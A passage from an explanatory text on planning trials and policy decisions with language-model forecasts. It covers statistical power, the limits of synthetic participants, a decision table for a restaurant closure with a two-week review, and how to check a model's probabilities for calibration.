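|---|---|---|---|
| 385 | 11% | 29% | 80% |
| 1,530 | 29% | 80% | over 99% |
| 6,080 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |

A team that planned for 10 pp would have only a 29% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 pp.

Cummins argues that researchers should not use synthetic participants for this purpose at all. They should instead simulate the trial under a range of explicit assumptions, as the table does in a simple form, and choose a sample that works across the plausible ones. Colleagues can then dispute each assumption. With a language model, two teams may get different effects because one wrote the profiles as prose and the other as bullet points, and neither can tell which is right. Even with no change in real people, changing the model's temperature can also alter the effect in SD units.

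This is a strong objection to planning a trial around one simulated effect, but it applies less to direct forecasts whose ranges researchers have checked against real results. If a model's 80% ranges have contained about 80% of past effects on similar outcomes, its ranges are a reasonable guide to which columns of the table to take seriously. Cummins also accepts other uses in planning, such as finding ambiguous survey questions, or writing the simulation code if a researcher checks it.

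Ordering a closure requires the most evidence, but waiting for that evidence makes the closure less effective. Suppose the government thinks the four-week restaurant closure discussed earlier is equally likely to prevent 6,000 admissions or 1,000. The table gives the net benefit in millions of dollars, assuming that a two-week delay reduces the admissions prevented by 40% and that a closure half as long has half the cost and half the benefit.

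| Choice | If the effect is large | If the effect is small | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close for four weeks | +300 | −200 | +50 |
| Wait two weeks for results from a neighboring country, then close only if the effect is large | +60 | 0 | +30 |
| Close now, and reopen after two weeks if the effect is small | +300 | −100 | +100 |

Waiting is the worst of these choices on average, even though it avoids any loss, and closing with a review is the best. The review also makes a less accurate forecast good enough, because closing is then worthwhile if the chance of a large effect is above 25%. A fixed four-week closure is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%.

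The review is useful only if the government can tell within two weeks whether the closure is working. Hospital admissions lag infections by about ten days, so officials would have to rely mainly on contacts and test results, and compare them with those in regions where restaurants stayed open. Some measures are harder to undo than a closure, and even a closure can't be fully reversed if restaurants go bankrupt before the review.

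To use a model's forecast here, the government would need to know that when the model gives compulsory measures a 40% chance of a large effect, about 40% of them have one. Researchers could test this by recording models' probabilities before some regions adopt a rule and others don't, then checking them against the measured differences between regions. They would need many such cases, because a single successful closure is consistent with a forecast of 25% or 90%.
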